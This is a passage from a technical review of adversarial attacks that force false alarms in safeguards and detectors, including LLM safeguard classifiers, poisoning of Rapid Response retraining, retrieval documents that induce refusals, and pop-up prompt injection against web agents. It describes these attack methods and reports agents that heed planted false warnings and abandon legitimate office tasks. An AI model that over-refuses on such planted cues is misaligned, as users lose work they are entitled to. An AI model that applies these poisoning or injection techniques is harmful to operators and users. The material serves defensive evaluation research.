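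The attacker may also want to hide a weakness. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a vulnerable server's responses before AI testing agents saw them. In 75 pairs of runs involving one kind of database attack, the agents properly verified the weakness in 44% of runs with unaltered responses and in none with altered ones. The agents made more attempts when the responses were altered, but none recovered the missing proof. Two other kinds of alteration lowered the rate less, from 84.0% to 58.7% and from 45.3% to 40.0%.

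The checks that resisted forgery do so only when the attacker does not control the server under test. That server receives the tester's secret value and the address it is supposed to contact, so a dishonest server can use both to forge a confirmation. When Fujiyama and Shamim gave the attacker control of the server, the attacker could forge confirmations for another 569 of the public scanner rules, which were all that remained.

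## Safeguards for language models: harmless requests blocked

Companies that run chatbots usually check each request before answering it, often with a safeguard classifier, a second language model that labels the request safe or unsafe. The service refuses requests labeled unsafe. Chatbots also learn during training to refuse some requests themselves, and some researchers count this as a safeguard too.

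A false alarm here is a refusal of a harmless question. A single refusal is an annoyance, and rewording the question may help. But an attacker who can make the safeguard refuse everything a person sends has cut that person off, even though the servers are working normally. Security researchers call this a denial of service. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on how much safeguards contribute to refusals, treats the share of harmless requests blocked as a measure of availability rather than a minor usability issue.

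Safeguards are also vulnerable to the more familiar kind of denial of service, which ties up a system's resources. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that makes a safeguard take up to 148 times as long to respond by prolonging its reasoning. This attack delays users without causing false alarms.

### A few words added to every request

Many programs for talking to chatbots wrap each question in a template, a fixed text kept in a settings file. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study first released in 2024, considered an attacker who can change that file, either through a software flaw or by offering a doctored template for download. The attacker adds a short piece of text, which then goes out with every question the user types. Writing f = 1 when the safeguard flags a request, the attacker wants

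f(q + t) = 0 and f(q + t′) = 1 for every harmless question q

where t is the original template and t′ the altered one. A single addition has to work for all questions, because the attacker does not know what the user will ask.

In the main tests, the attacker had white-box access to three versions of Llama Guard, a free safeguard from Meta, and to Vicuna, a small chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests. The harmless questions covered general knowledge, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension, with separate sets for designing and measuring the attack. The study's "success rate" is the false-alarm rate under attack, meaning the share of harmless questions that the safeguard flags.

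Zhang, Xiong and Mao set no fixed limit on the length of the addition, but their search penalised extra characters. It also penalised any similarity in meaning to the openly harmful request it started from. The firm limits were on vocabulary, with one setting allowing only English words and a stricter one also banning a list of toxic words. The table shows the share of harmless questions blocked and, in brackets, the average number of characters added.

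| Safeguard | Any text, at the end | No toxic words, at the end | No toxic words, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% (42) | 81.3% (55) | 39.3% (53) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% (35) | 97.8% (55) | 64.8% (77) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% (40) | 97.6% (49) | 81.8% (57) |
| Vicuna | 99.9% (28) | 98.1% (35) | 88.5% (33) |

The ban on toxic words matters because this study had only an automatic similarity score to check whether altered requests were still harmless, whereas Hu and colleagues had reviewers judge altered text in JevAdvBench. If the addition contains words about weapons, a safeguard may be right to flag the request. That objection is much weaker with toxic words banned, and Llama Guard 2 and 3 still blocked nearly everything when the addition came at the end, so most of those alarms were probably false.

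The share of harmless requests blocked, averaged over the study's seven white-box settings, rose from 76% for the first version of Llama Guard to 90% for the second and 93% for the third. The attack also worked better on short questions than on long ones, presumably because the addition makes up more of a short request.

An attacker who could only send requests and read the replies still got Llama Guard 3 to block 85% of questions by adding text to the end of them. The same kind of attack reached 53% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Text designed against Llama Guard 3 caused GPT-4o to refuse only 0.7% of questions. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that better reasoning protected GPT-4o. That may be right, but GPT-4o's low rates come only from weaker attacks, because outsiders cannot run the white-box attack on a closed model.

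Two existing defences reduced the attack's success, but with either one in place, the safeguard caught less than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of unaltered harmless requests.

### Newer safeguards

For more recent safeguards, most published false-alarm rates come from tests without an attacker. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on harmless prompts that happen to contain words typical of attacks. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two such words and 2.65% of those with three. Granite, another safeguard, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three.

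Difficult subject matter can cause more false alarms than suspicious words do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes safeguards developed at Anthropic, reports false-alarm rates of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness, so false alarms may become less common as safeguards improve.

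Neither kind of test measures what an attacker could do. Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 0.88% of the prompts containing suspicious words in *Safety Reconstructed*, but a white-box attacker got it to block 98.8% of harmless questions.

Attackers can also cause false alarms in safeguards that read images. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes harmless images altered so that a safeguard flags any request containing them. The attacker does not need access to the victim's computer. The victim only has to find one of these images and ask a chatbot about it.

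An attacker can make a chatbot refuse a harmless question by planting a document for it to retrieve. In some earlier attacks, the document told the chatbot to discuss something harmful, so that it would refuse to answer the user. This rarely works on the newest models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran one of these attacks on a standard set of questions in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*. It succeeded 74.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 5.6% on GPT-5.2. Their own attack, with a budget of one document per question, gives the model a reason to refuse, such as an invented court order covering the subject of the question. They tested it on nine models, after a filter had removed documents that looked like commands. It did 67.3% better than the average of the best earlier attacks, a relative gain like going from 30% to 50%.

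### False warnings to AI agents

An AI agent that sends messages or publishes documents also has to decide when to stop. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings, such as an urgent compliance notice, in documents that agents read during office tasks. The official records were unchanged, so the right response was to check if necessary and then finish the task. Xiao replayed the steps of 63 tasks to see whether the warning would reach the agent, and kept the 51 where it did.

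Each agent attempted every task with and without the warning. Xiao then counted the tasks that an agent completed without the warning but not with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, these made up 9.8% of tasks under ordinary instructions and 86.3% when Xiao told the agent to put caution first. Without the warning, Gemini completed 96% of the tasks under both sets of instructions, so the cautious version would have seemed just as useful in a test without an attacker.

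Successful attacks rose from 21.6% to 64.7% of tasks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 figures understate the change because Xiao divides by all 51 tasks, including those the agent failed even without a warning, and caution made such failures more common. The attack success rate, which counts only tasks the agent completed without a warning, rose from 14 of 45 (31%) to 21 of 36 (58%).

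Agents told to put caution first completed few tasks when documents contained false warnings. They completed many more when told to check warnings against official records and given labels showing how far to trust each source. On 15 such tasks, Gemini completed 100% under the original instructions, 13% when told to put caution first and 100% when told to verify. GPT-5.4 completed 67%, 33% and 73%. Verification therefore mainly reversed the harm done by the cautious instructions. Xiao supplied the trust labels, but a working system would have to establish where each document came from.

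In another test, Xiao also changed the official approval records. The agents then stopped on 93% to 100% of tasks. Xiao does not count these stops as errors, because the tasks no longer had approval and stopping was correct.

### Rapid Poison: a budget counted in training samples

An attacker can also corrupt the safeguard itself, so that users trigger false alarms with ordinary questions. In a simple version of this attack, Zhang, Xiong and Mao fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten examples of harmless questions followed by refusals, and it then refused 57.4% of harmless questions. GPT-4o refused only 2.3% after the same training. The attacker needs control over some of the training data, which few outsiders have.

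*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Rapid Response, a method for updating safeguards against new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Rapid Response collects jailbreaks that got past the safeguard, has a language model write variations on each, and trains the safeguard to flag them. According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic uses this method. The attacker submits working jailbreaks that also contain instructions for the model writing the variations. That model then writes harmless text of a kind the attacker has chosen, and the safeguard learns to treat such text as unsafe.

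The attacker's budget is the share of training samples that this process corrupts. Huang and colleagues trained Llama Guard 4 on N = 6,000 samples, half of them generated from jailbreaks and half taken from harmless conversations. Each submitted jailbreak produced an average of α = 3.33 samples, so corrupting a share p = 1% takes

r = p × N ÷ α = 0.01 × 6,000 ÷ 3.33 ≈ 18 jailbreaks

There were 900 jailbreaks in all, so the attacker had to supply 2% of them. The true share of corrupted samples is somewhat below 1% because the hidden instructions do not always work.

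In the first experiments, the attacker chose a format. The table gives the share of harmless exam questions that the safeguard flagged after a 1% attack. The attacker's examples came from the same collection as the standard questions, while the harder questions came from a different collection.

| Format targeted | Standard questions, same format | Harder questions, same format | Standard questions, worst other format |
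|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 2.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23.2% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 7.7% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

JSON, HTML and YAML are ways of marking up text for computers. Without poisoning, the false alarm rate was about 0% for every format before and after the update, so the update alone did not cause the false alarms.

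The attacker could also target questions on a chosen subject. When targeted, professional law had 98% of its questions flagged, econometrics 96%, international law 75%, machine learning 73% and school biology 47%. The safeguard flagged an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects, and without poisoning the rates were again near zero. After an attack on the name "ChatGPT", the safeguard flagged 98% of questions mentioning it, but only 19% of those mentioning its competitor Claude. A company could use such an attack to block questions that mention a rival's product.

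Making the safeguard block all kinds of requests was harder. With 5% of the samples corrupted, it flagged 39% to 50% of harmless requests in four general collections, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% after a clean update. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, up to 88% with 1% of the samples corrupted, which does not match these detailed results.

Nobody alters the questions in these tests, so they are certainly harmless. The audit has to cover the submitted jailbreaks instead, because Rapid Response would not collect a submission that didn't work as a jailbreak. Huang and colleagues had an AI model judge the jailbreaks. It rated 97% of the poisoned jailbreaks and 90% of the ordinary ones as harmful, and found that 88% of the poisoned jailbreaks and 89% of the ordinary ones pursued the intended harmful aim.

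A routine test for false alarms could easily miss this attack. After poisoning aimed at programming tasks, the safeguard flagged all of them and none of a set of general conversations. An operator who tested the update only on general conversations would have approved it. Testers need to measure the false alarm rate separately for each format and subject, though the attacker may still have picked one they left out.

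An AI model that screened each submitted jailbreak before use missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. When a model trained to ignore hidden instructions wrote the variations, false alarms on law questions fell from 98% to 0%. However, Huang and colleagues used fixed wording not adapted to either defence, and they expect a more determined attacker to do better.

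### RedHerring: false alarms about tampering

Rusert's RedHerring attack targets detectors of tampered text. It adds words until the detector raises an alarm, while the main classifier's answer stays correct.

All three detectors in the study measure how the classifier's output changes when its input is slightly altered. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops by more than 0.05. WDR removes words one at a time and checks whether the resulting changes in output form a pattern that suggests an attack. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the text's numerical representation and flags the text if the classifier's prediction changes.

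Rusert gives "false positive rates" for each detector, which vary with the classifier and the set of texts. Nearly all these figures equal the drop in the detector's accuracy, which means that they measure the increase in false alarms rather than the total. The accuracy figures show the total as well:

| Detector | Published rate (the increase) | Flagged before the attack | Flagged after the attack |
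|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 40–80% | 8–51% | 61–97% |
| WDR | 12–69% | 9–45% | 25–96% |
| UAPAD | 19–52% | 10–43% | 35–83% |

The attack is therefore more damaging than the published rates suggest, but the detectors were already poor without it. Even the best combination flagged about 8% of unaltered texts, which would be a heavy burden for moderators on a busy website.

In a small study, three people saw 120 texts along with the classifier's and the detector's answers, and judged whether somebody had altered each text to trick the classifier. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered by a conventional attack and 41% of texts altered by RedHerring. This supports the claim that RedHerring makes the detector look unreliable, but it doesn't show that moderators would stop trusting the detector over time, which is the harm the attack is meant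 to cause. The three people agreed only moderately with each other (average kappa 0.31).

Rusert proposes a confidence check as a first defence. When the detector raises an alarm, the system cancels it if the classifier's confidence in its answer exceeds a cut-off C. This should work because an attack on the classifier usually leaves the classifier's confidence low, while RedHerring does not. With C at about 0.9, FGWS correctly passed 82.6% of RedHerring texts from a collection of news articles, up from 34.9%, but it caught 88.9% of texts altered by the conventional attack, down from 96.8%. The results for WDR were similar but slightly weaker.

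Rusert chose the cut-off after seeing these results and tested it only on the news articles. The test left out UAPAD because it doesn't give the required kind of score. The attacks also weren't designed to get around the check. Someone using RedHerring could look for added words that leave the classifier correct but less than 90% confident, so that the false alarm remains. Two of the five examples in the paper already meet that condition. Someone attacking the classifier could try to make it give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the check would then cancel a correct alarm.

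Retraining the detector helped less. Rusert retrained WDR on RedHerring texts and then ran the attack again, this time against the retrained detector. WDR's accuracy on the altered film reviews rose from 3–11% to 12–16%, depending on the classifier.

### What retraining can cost

Rerunning the attack after retraining is the right test of a hardened detector, but it doesn't show how the retraining affects everyone else. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, measured that effect for AI agents that use websites. In their attacks, an innocent-looking pop-up leads the agent to download a file, type into a fake sign-in page or grant a permission. They count the agent as compromised if it does any of these before the detector raises an alarm, which ends the task.

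They tested two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also gets a list of the page's buttons and links. The WARD-2B detector gave both agents little protection, so they retrained it on their attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the malicious links.

| | Screenshot agent, before | Screenshot agent, after | Agent with page elements, before | Agent with page elements, after |
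|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised on attack pages | 91.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups from another benchmark | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 42.1% |

The false alarms occurred on benign pages that nobody had altered to set off the detector. Their rates are therefore clean false-alarm rates, which can be compared with the 26.05% for hard chemistry questions but not with the 98.8% for Llama Guard 3 under attack.

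The retrained detector had probably learned to treat pop-ups in general as a sign of attack. The defenders themselves seem to have created the kind of false association that Huang and colleagues' attacker planted deliberately. Ahsan and Liu's retrained intrusion detector had the opposite problem. It stopped raising false alarms about padded sensor readings but missed more port scans.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common malicious pop-ups are. If a share q of pop-ups is malicious, the number of extra false alarms for each compromise prevented is

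(1 − q) × ΔF ÷ (q × ΔC)

where ΔF is the rise in the false-alarm rate and ΔC the fall in the compromise rate. Suppose that one pop-up in 1,000 is malicious. For the screenshot agent, retraining then interrupts about 413 harmless tasks for each compromise it prevents (0.999 × 0.378 ÷ (0.001 × 0.915)). For the other agent, the figure is about 868. A bank might accept that for transfers of money, but few people would accept it for comparing the prices of headphones.

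The benefit of retraining is also less certain than its drawback. The fall to 0% was measured on the original, fixed attack pages, which were also used for retraining. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues let an attacker adapt the pop-ups to each defence, the compromise rate for another detector, SnapGuard, rose from 24.3% to 78.3% on the screenshot agent. They do not report testing the retrained WARD-2B against such an attacker.

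The measured false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of harmless pages. On ordinary home pages, with or without a cookie banner, the original WARD-2B raised no false alarms in 60 runs with each agent. DeAction, a guard that checks whether each action fits the user's task, raised them in 5 of 60 runs with the screenshot agent and 43 of 60 with the other. A test of the retrained detector also needs harmless pop-ups, because the detector is likely to mistake them for attacks. Someone who wanted to keep AI agents away from a competitor's shop could easily use such pop-ups. At a false-alarm rate of 76.7%, an advertisement in the form of an ordinary notice might be enough, without any optimisation.

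## AI-Guardian: what a near-total success rate proves and what a low one does not

A low attack success rate, such as the 0% on WARD-2B's own training pages, can make a detector look safer than it is. AI-Guardian is an unusually clear example, because some of its published success rates were impossibly low. Zhu, Zhang and Chen presented this defence for image classifiers at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

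AI-Guardian was meant to stop altered images from getting any kind of wrong label. The case therefore concerns misclassification in general, but the reasoning also applies to false alarms, which are one kind of wrong label.

### Success rates too low to be possible

Pixel values in these tests lay between 0 and 1, and the budget limited how far each could change. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, pointed out that the defence's paper reported attack success below 30% even at a budget of 2.0, which is twice the range.

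A budget of 1.0 lets an attacker turn any image into any other, such as a handwritten 3 into a handwritten 7. A classifier that reads 7s correctly would then output "7", and the test would count this as a successful attack because the original label was 3. The true success rate at 1.0 is therefore close to 100% for any classifier that works at all. Even a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat gray, as Carlini and colleagues noted in their 2019 guide, and the classifier must then give every image the same label. With ten digits in equal numbers, that label is wrong for nine in ten images.

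The attacks in the AI-Guardian paper had therefore missed most of the successes available at large budgets. Nobody had reason to trust the same attacks at small budgets, where successful alterations are harder to find. Carlini listed several departures from the guide's checks:

| Check | AI-Guardian's paper, according to Carlini |
|---|---|
| A larger budget should never lower the success rate | On handwritten digits, Auto-PGD succeeded 20% of the time at 0.75 and under 10% at 1.0 |
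| With an unlimited budget, success should reach 100% | Under 30% at 2.0, and under 15% when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image |
| The graph of success against budget should extend until attacks reach 100% | No attack reached it |
| If a defence relies on a secret, queries should not reveal it | No attempt to extract the secret |
| Attacks on a randomised defence should allow for its random choices | No such attack |

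Carlini then attacked the official version of AI-Guardian at a budget of 0.25, which the defence's own paper had used for handwritten digits. The attack made the classifier give 92% of the images the intended wrong label and the other 8% a different wrong label, so accuracy fell to 0%. For a detector, the rate of intended wrong labels and the overall error rate would be the same, because a harmless input has only one wrong label. Carlini also trained 100 models with different secrets, and the attack had a success rate above 90% on each. The language model GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction. The designers of AI-Guardian acknowledged that the attack worked.

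### Why one success outweighs many failures

A claim of robustness covers every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Write Rₐ(ε) for the share of inputs on which attack a succeeds at budget ε, and R*(ε) for the share on which at least one permitted change would succeed. No attack can do better than the best permitted change, so

Rₐ(ε) ≤ R*(ε) for every attack a

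The claim "no one can get more than 5% of genuine photographs flagged" is about R*. If one attack gets 98% flagged, R* is at least 98% and the claim is false. An attack that gets 2% flagged shows only that R* is at least 2%, so R* could still be anywhere from 2% to 100%. PGD gave only a lower bound in CivicBench for the same reason. Twenty failed attacks would not prove the claim either, although they are better evidence than one if they differ in kind and each works well on other detectors.

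Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, give an idea of how much the untried attacks can matter. They took well-known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. On handwritten digits, they measured the smallest budget at which each attack brought a classifier's accuracy below 1%. The best new attack needed a budget 41% smaller than the best known one when the budget limited the number of altered pixels, and 50% smaller when it limited the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares). The reduction was only 8% when the budget limited the largest change to any pixel, as in most of the image tests described so far. The choice of 1% affects the ranking, because two known attacks that reduced accuracy very quickly never quite got it below 1% and so counted as failures.

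### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

A low success rate would be better evidence if the tester could show that the attack finds weaknesses where they exist. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed planting a weakness and checking whether the attack finds it.

For each test image, the tester generates two sets of random variations, one well inside the budget and one exactly at its limit. The tester keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer with a new one trained to tell the two sets apart. Once the new layer sorts them perfectly, the tester knows that at least one permitted alteration of the image changes the answer. The tester then runs the original attack on the modified network. If the attack can't find this planted weakness, it is unlikely to find a real one.

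Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, requiring the attack to succeed on 95% of images. Eleven evaluations failed, and stronger attacks have since broken all 13 defences. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted weakness on only 4% of images, because a programming error let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. With the error fixed and more attack steps, the attack found the weakness on 100% of images, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to about 1%.

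Three of the defences included a detector that rejects suspicious images. For these, Zimmermann and colleagues added an inverted test, in which the attack must find a planted alteration that the detector flags. They wanted to expose attacks that ignored the detector, but the attack's goal in this test is close to that of a forced false alarm. Someone who got only 2% of harmless emails flagged could adapt the test to check whether their attack was good at setting off the filter. One published attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Its replacement, which accounted for the detector, scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

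Passing the test does not prove that an evaluation is sound, because two flawed evaluations passed. For one, the test was too easy, since random changes found the planted weakness on more than 75% of images. In the other, the attack worked but the researchers had used it wrongly. They had it push the classifier away from whatever answer it gave, even when that answer was already wrong, so it corrected some of the classifier's mistakes.

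An attack can fail the test and still break a defence. For four of the defences, even the later attacks that broke them failed the test. Those attacks could probably be improved.

### What a confidence interval covers

Sampling error is a separate problem from a weak attack. Suppose that an attack gets 98 of 100 harmless inputs flagged. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 93.0% to 99.8%. If it gets none of the 100 flagged, the interval starts at zero, and its upper end p is the rate at which 100 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

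(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 3.6%

The first result implies that R* is very probably above 93%. The second puts no upper limit on R*, because a different attack might succeed on all 100 of the same inputs. Testing more inputs doesn't solve this. With 10,000 images, the sampling error in a figure of 60.15% would be about one percentage point, but the defence with that published accuracy turned out to be about 59 points less accurate.

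The number of successes needed to refute a claim depends on the claim. One success refutes the claim that nobody can get any genuine photograph flagged. To refute a claim that the success rate is at most 5%, a tester with 100 photographs needs at least 11 successes, since the interval for 10 (4.9% to 17.6%) still includes 5%. These calculations assume that the inputs are independent and typical of those the claim covers, so a hundred frames from one video would count as closer to one input than to a hundred.

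### What near-total success adds

A few successful attacks show that a detector can be fooled, perhaps only on inputs that were already just below the threshold. Near-total success shows that the attack works on almost every tested input, which matters most to people who can't choose the input.

An attacker who only wants to waste a moderator's time can choose which photographs to use. At a success rate of 2%, trying 100 photographs gives an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and about 1,500 photographs would produce 30. An attacker who wants one particular piece of footage flagged, such as the politician's supporter who wants a genuine video labelled as fake, has only that footage to work with and will usually fail at 2% but usually succeed at 98%.

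The budget also has to be small enough for a high success rate to be evidence against the detector. At a budget of 1.0, an attacker could replace every digit with a different one, and the attack could succeed every time even against a perfect classifier, which would correctly read the new digit. The same applies to forced false alarms. A high success rate therefore counts against the detector only at an audited budget, though a low rate at a very large budget still shows that the attack is weak.

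Carlini's attack stayed within the budget from the defence's own paper, which is enough to refute that paper's claim. But staying within that budget doesn't guarantee that every altered digit still looked like the original. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately changed the true labels of digits with an only slightly larger budget, so it would be worthwhile to check the labels of Carlini's altered digits too.

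### Averaging over attacks or counting inputs

Suppose that three attacks get 60, 50 and 10 of the same 100 genuine photographs flagged. The average success rate is 40%, and the strongest attack's rate is 60%. Depending on how far the attacks overlap, the share of photographs on which at least one succeeds could be anything from 60% to 100%. In general,

max Rₐ ≤ R_any ≤ min(1, ΣRₐ)

where R_any is the share on which any of the attacks succeeds. The average describes an attacker who picks an attack at random. Someone who can try all three and check the results before sending anything achieves R_any.

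Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, count this way for detectors of altered images. They attack each image in several ways, discard the versions that fail to fool the classifier, and credit the detector only if it catches every remaining version. The attacks use four objectives, which are formulas the attacker tries to maximise. With a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, a detector called KD-BU had an AUROC between 69.8% and 74.3% against each objective separately, but 50.9% against all four together, which is about the same as guessing. The test measures misses, not false alarms. The attackers also know nothing about the detector, so an adaptive attacker would probably do more damage.

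Another detector, FS, had a higher AUROC against all four objectives combined (75.4%) than against one of them alone (73.5%). This is possible because the two figures cover different images. If an attack fails to fool the classifier on an image, that image drops out of the attack's own score but stays in the combined score if another attack succeeds on it. Using the same images for every score would remove the discrepancy.

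No single attack in Sheatsley and colleagues' collection was best at every budget, so they defined a combined attack that uses whichever one lowers accuracy most at each budget. The combined attack uses the same attack on every input at a given budget, so it corresponds to the 60% in the example with photographs and can understate what an attacker could do by choosing an attack for each input.

For each image, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest successful change that any attack in their pool finds. They call the resulting curve of accuracy against budget the attack frontier. They then looked for combinations of attacks that come close to the frontier but need less computation, and compared these with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On 13 defences not used to choose the combinations, their largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under one measure of distance,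 12 under another and 10 under a third. But AutoAttack was already close to the frontier, scoring at least 93.7% on every defence, where 100% means reaching it. So for well-studied image defences, a good standard set of attacks may miss little that the rest of the pool would find.

Counting an attack as successful if any one of its attempts is flagged can mislead when the detector is inconsistent. Suppose an AI judge flags a harmless message 1% of the time by chance. After 50 attempts, about 40% of messages will have been flagged at least once, even if the alterations have no effect. Testers can measure this chance rate by also sending each unaltered message 50 times.

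### A guarantee that assumes nobody is attacking

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee about false alarms. Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, tested two methods of this kind, which look for unusual items such as fraudulent card payments. Each method scores every new item for strangeness and compares it with n calibration items, which are past items known to be normal:

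p = (1 + number of calibration items with a higher score) ÷ (n + 1)

A payment stranger than all of 1,000 calibration payments gets a p of about 0.001. The method then flags the items with the smallest values, using a cut-off that depends on how many items it flags. If it flags R of m new items, the cut-off is

p ≤ α × R ÷ m

where α is the target for the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are really normal. This is different from the false-alarm rate, which divides by all the normal items instead of all the flagged ones.

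The false discovery rate is guaranteed to stay at or below α as long as the normal items, old and new, are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. An attacker who alters some of the new items breaks that assumption.

In the main tests, 100 of 1,000 new items were truly unusual, and the target false discovery rate was 10%. The data covered card payments, space shuttle sensors, network connections and mammograms. Without an attack, the first method, AdaDetect, had a false discovery rate between 1% and 8%. When the attacker altered 200 items, the rate rose to between 45% and 70%. Attackers who knew only which new items the method had flagged did about as well as attackers who knew everything. When an attacker with this limited knowledge altered only 10 items, the rate stayed within the target, between 7% and 10%. For a version of the second method with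 a stronger guarantee, the rate still rose to between 41% and 69% when the attacker altered 200 of 2,000 items.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the increase. If the method catches all 100 unusual items and also flags the 200 altered ones, two thirds of its discoveries are false. The altered items also loosen the cut-off for all the other items. With about 100 items flagged, the cut-off is p ≤ 0.01, which about 9 of the 900 normal items meet by chance. With about 300 flagged, it is p ≤ 0.03, which about 21 of the 700 unaltered normal items meet by chance. Some customers would have their payments flagged because an attacker altered other people's payments. The false-alarm rate rises from about 1% to about 25% (221 of 900).

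Zhang and colleagues' attacks tried to keep each change small but set no limit on it, and the study doesn't report checking that the altered items were still normal. The results show that the guarantee fails once enough items are altered, but not how much alteration an audited budget would allow.

### Objections to counting worst cases

Carlini's attacker had only the access that AI-Guardian's own assumptions allowed: full knowledge of the public model, and the ability to send images to the defended version and see its scores. The common objection that testers give attackers unrealistic access therefore doesn't apply here. It is stronger in other cases. For example, text designed with full access to Llama Guard 3 had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack must stay within the limits stated in the defence's claim, so a white-box attack doesn't refute a defence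 that claims to resist only outsiders, though the result may still be useful.

Others object that the budgets, which limit numerical change, match real threats imperfectly. Carlini and colleagues accept this criticism, citing *Motivating the Rules of the Game* (Gilmer and others, 2018), but reply that a system that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. This is reasonable if a real attacker can make the small changes, but sometimes they can't. In CivicBench, ordinary video compression undid almost half of the successful framing attacks on STREAM, and in FraudBench most of the altered loan records that fooled one model could not have existed.

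A tester can also choose which cells to publish. Suppose a detector's true attacked false-alarm rate is 5% in each of 100 cells, and the tester tries 20 inputs in each. There is an 80% chance that luck alone will produce at least one cell with four or more false alarms, a rate of 20% or higher. Rerunning the attack on new inputs would expose this. Luck can't explain 98 false alarms in 100, and a failure that large refutes a general claim of robustness even if the tester tried many other attacks first. Selection does more harm when the aim is to compare detectors or describe typical performance. A reader who saw only the few cells in which Shill and Nandi's detectors flagged most human documents would misjudge the rest.

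The worst case may also be rare in practice. If attackers alter a share q of harmless inputs, the overall false-alarm rate is

(1 − q) × clean false-alarm rate + q × attacked false-alarm rate

With a clean rate of 1%, an attacked rate of 98% and one altered input in 10,000, the overall rate is 1.01%. An operator interested only in the average could ignore the attack. But attackers choose their victims, and someone whose genuine footage an opponent has altered faces the 98% rate. The share q can also grow once an attack is public and easy to use. The objection is more persuasive against defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Carlini and colleagues grant that if attacks are very unlikely and errors do little harm, any such reduction may be unjustified.

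### What to report about a failure cell

Many of these disputes are easier to settle if other people can repeat the test. The report of a failure cell should give:

- the claim under test and the criterion for failure, with evidence that the tester fixed both before seeing the results
- the exact version of the detector, its threshold and its clean false-alarm rate on the same inputs
- what the attacker knew and could do, including the number of queries
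- the attack and all its settings, with the code and the trained model if possible (Carlini and colleagues mention a group of researchers who spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them)
- the budget and its unit, the results of the limit, label and feasibility checks, and the number of inputs discarded
- the number of inputs flagged and the number tested, with a confidence interval, because a percentage alone hides the size of the sample
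- the result for each input, so that others can combine it with the results of their own attacks
- the results for the other cells, including the attacks that failed and any evidence that those attacks were strong enough to succeed
- any repair that removes the failure, what it costs in misses or false alarms on ordinary inputs, and which attacks still work afterwards, as the ConfGuard study did for its patient attacker
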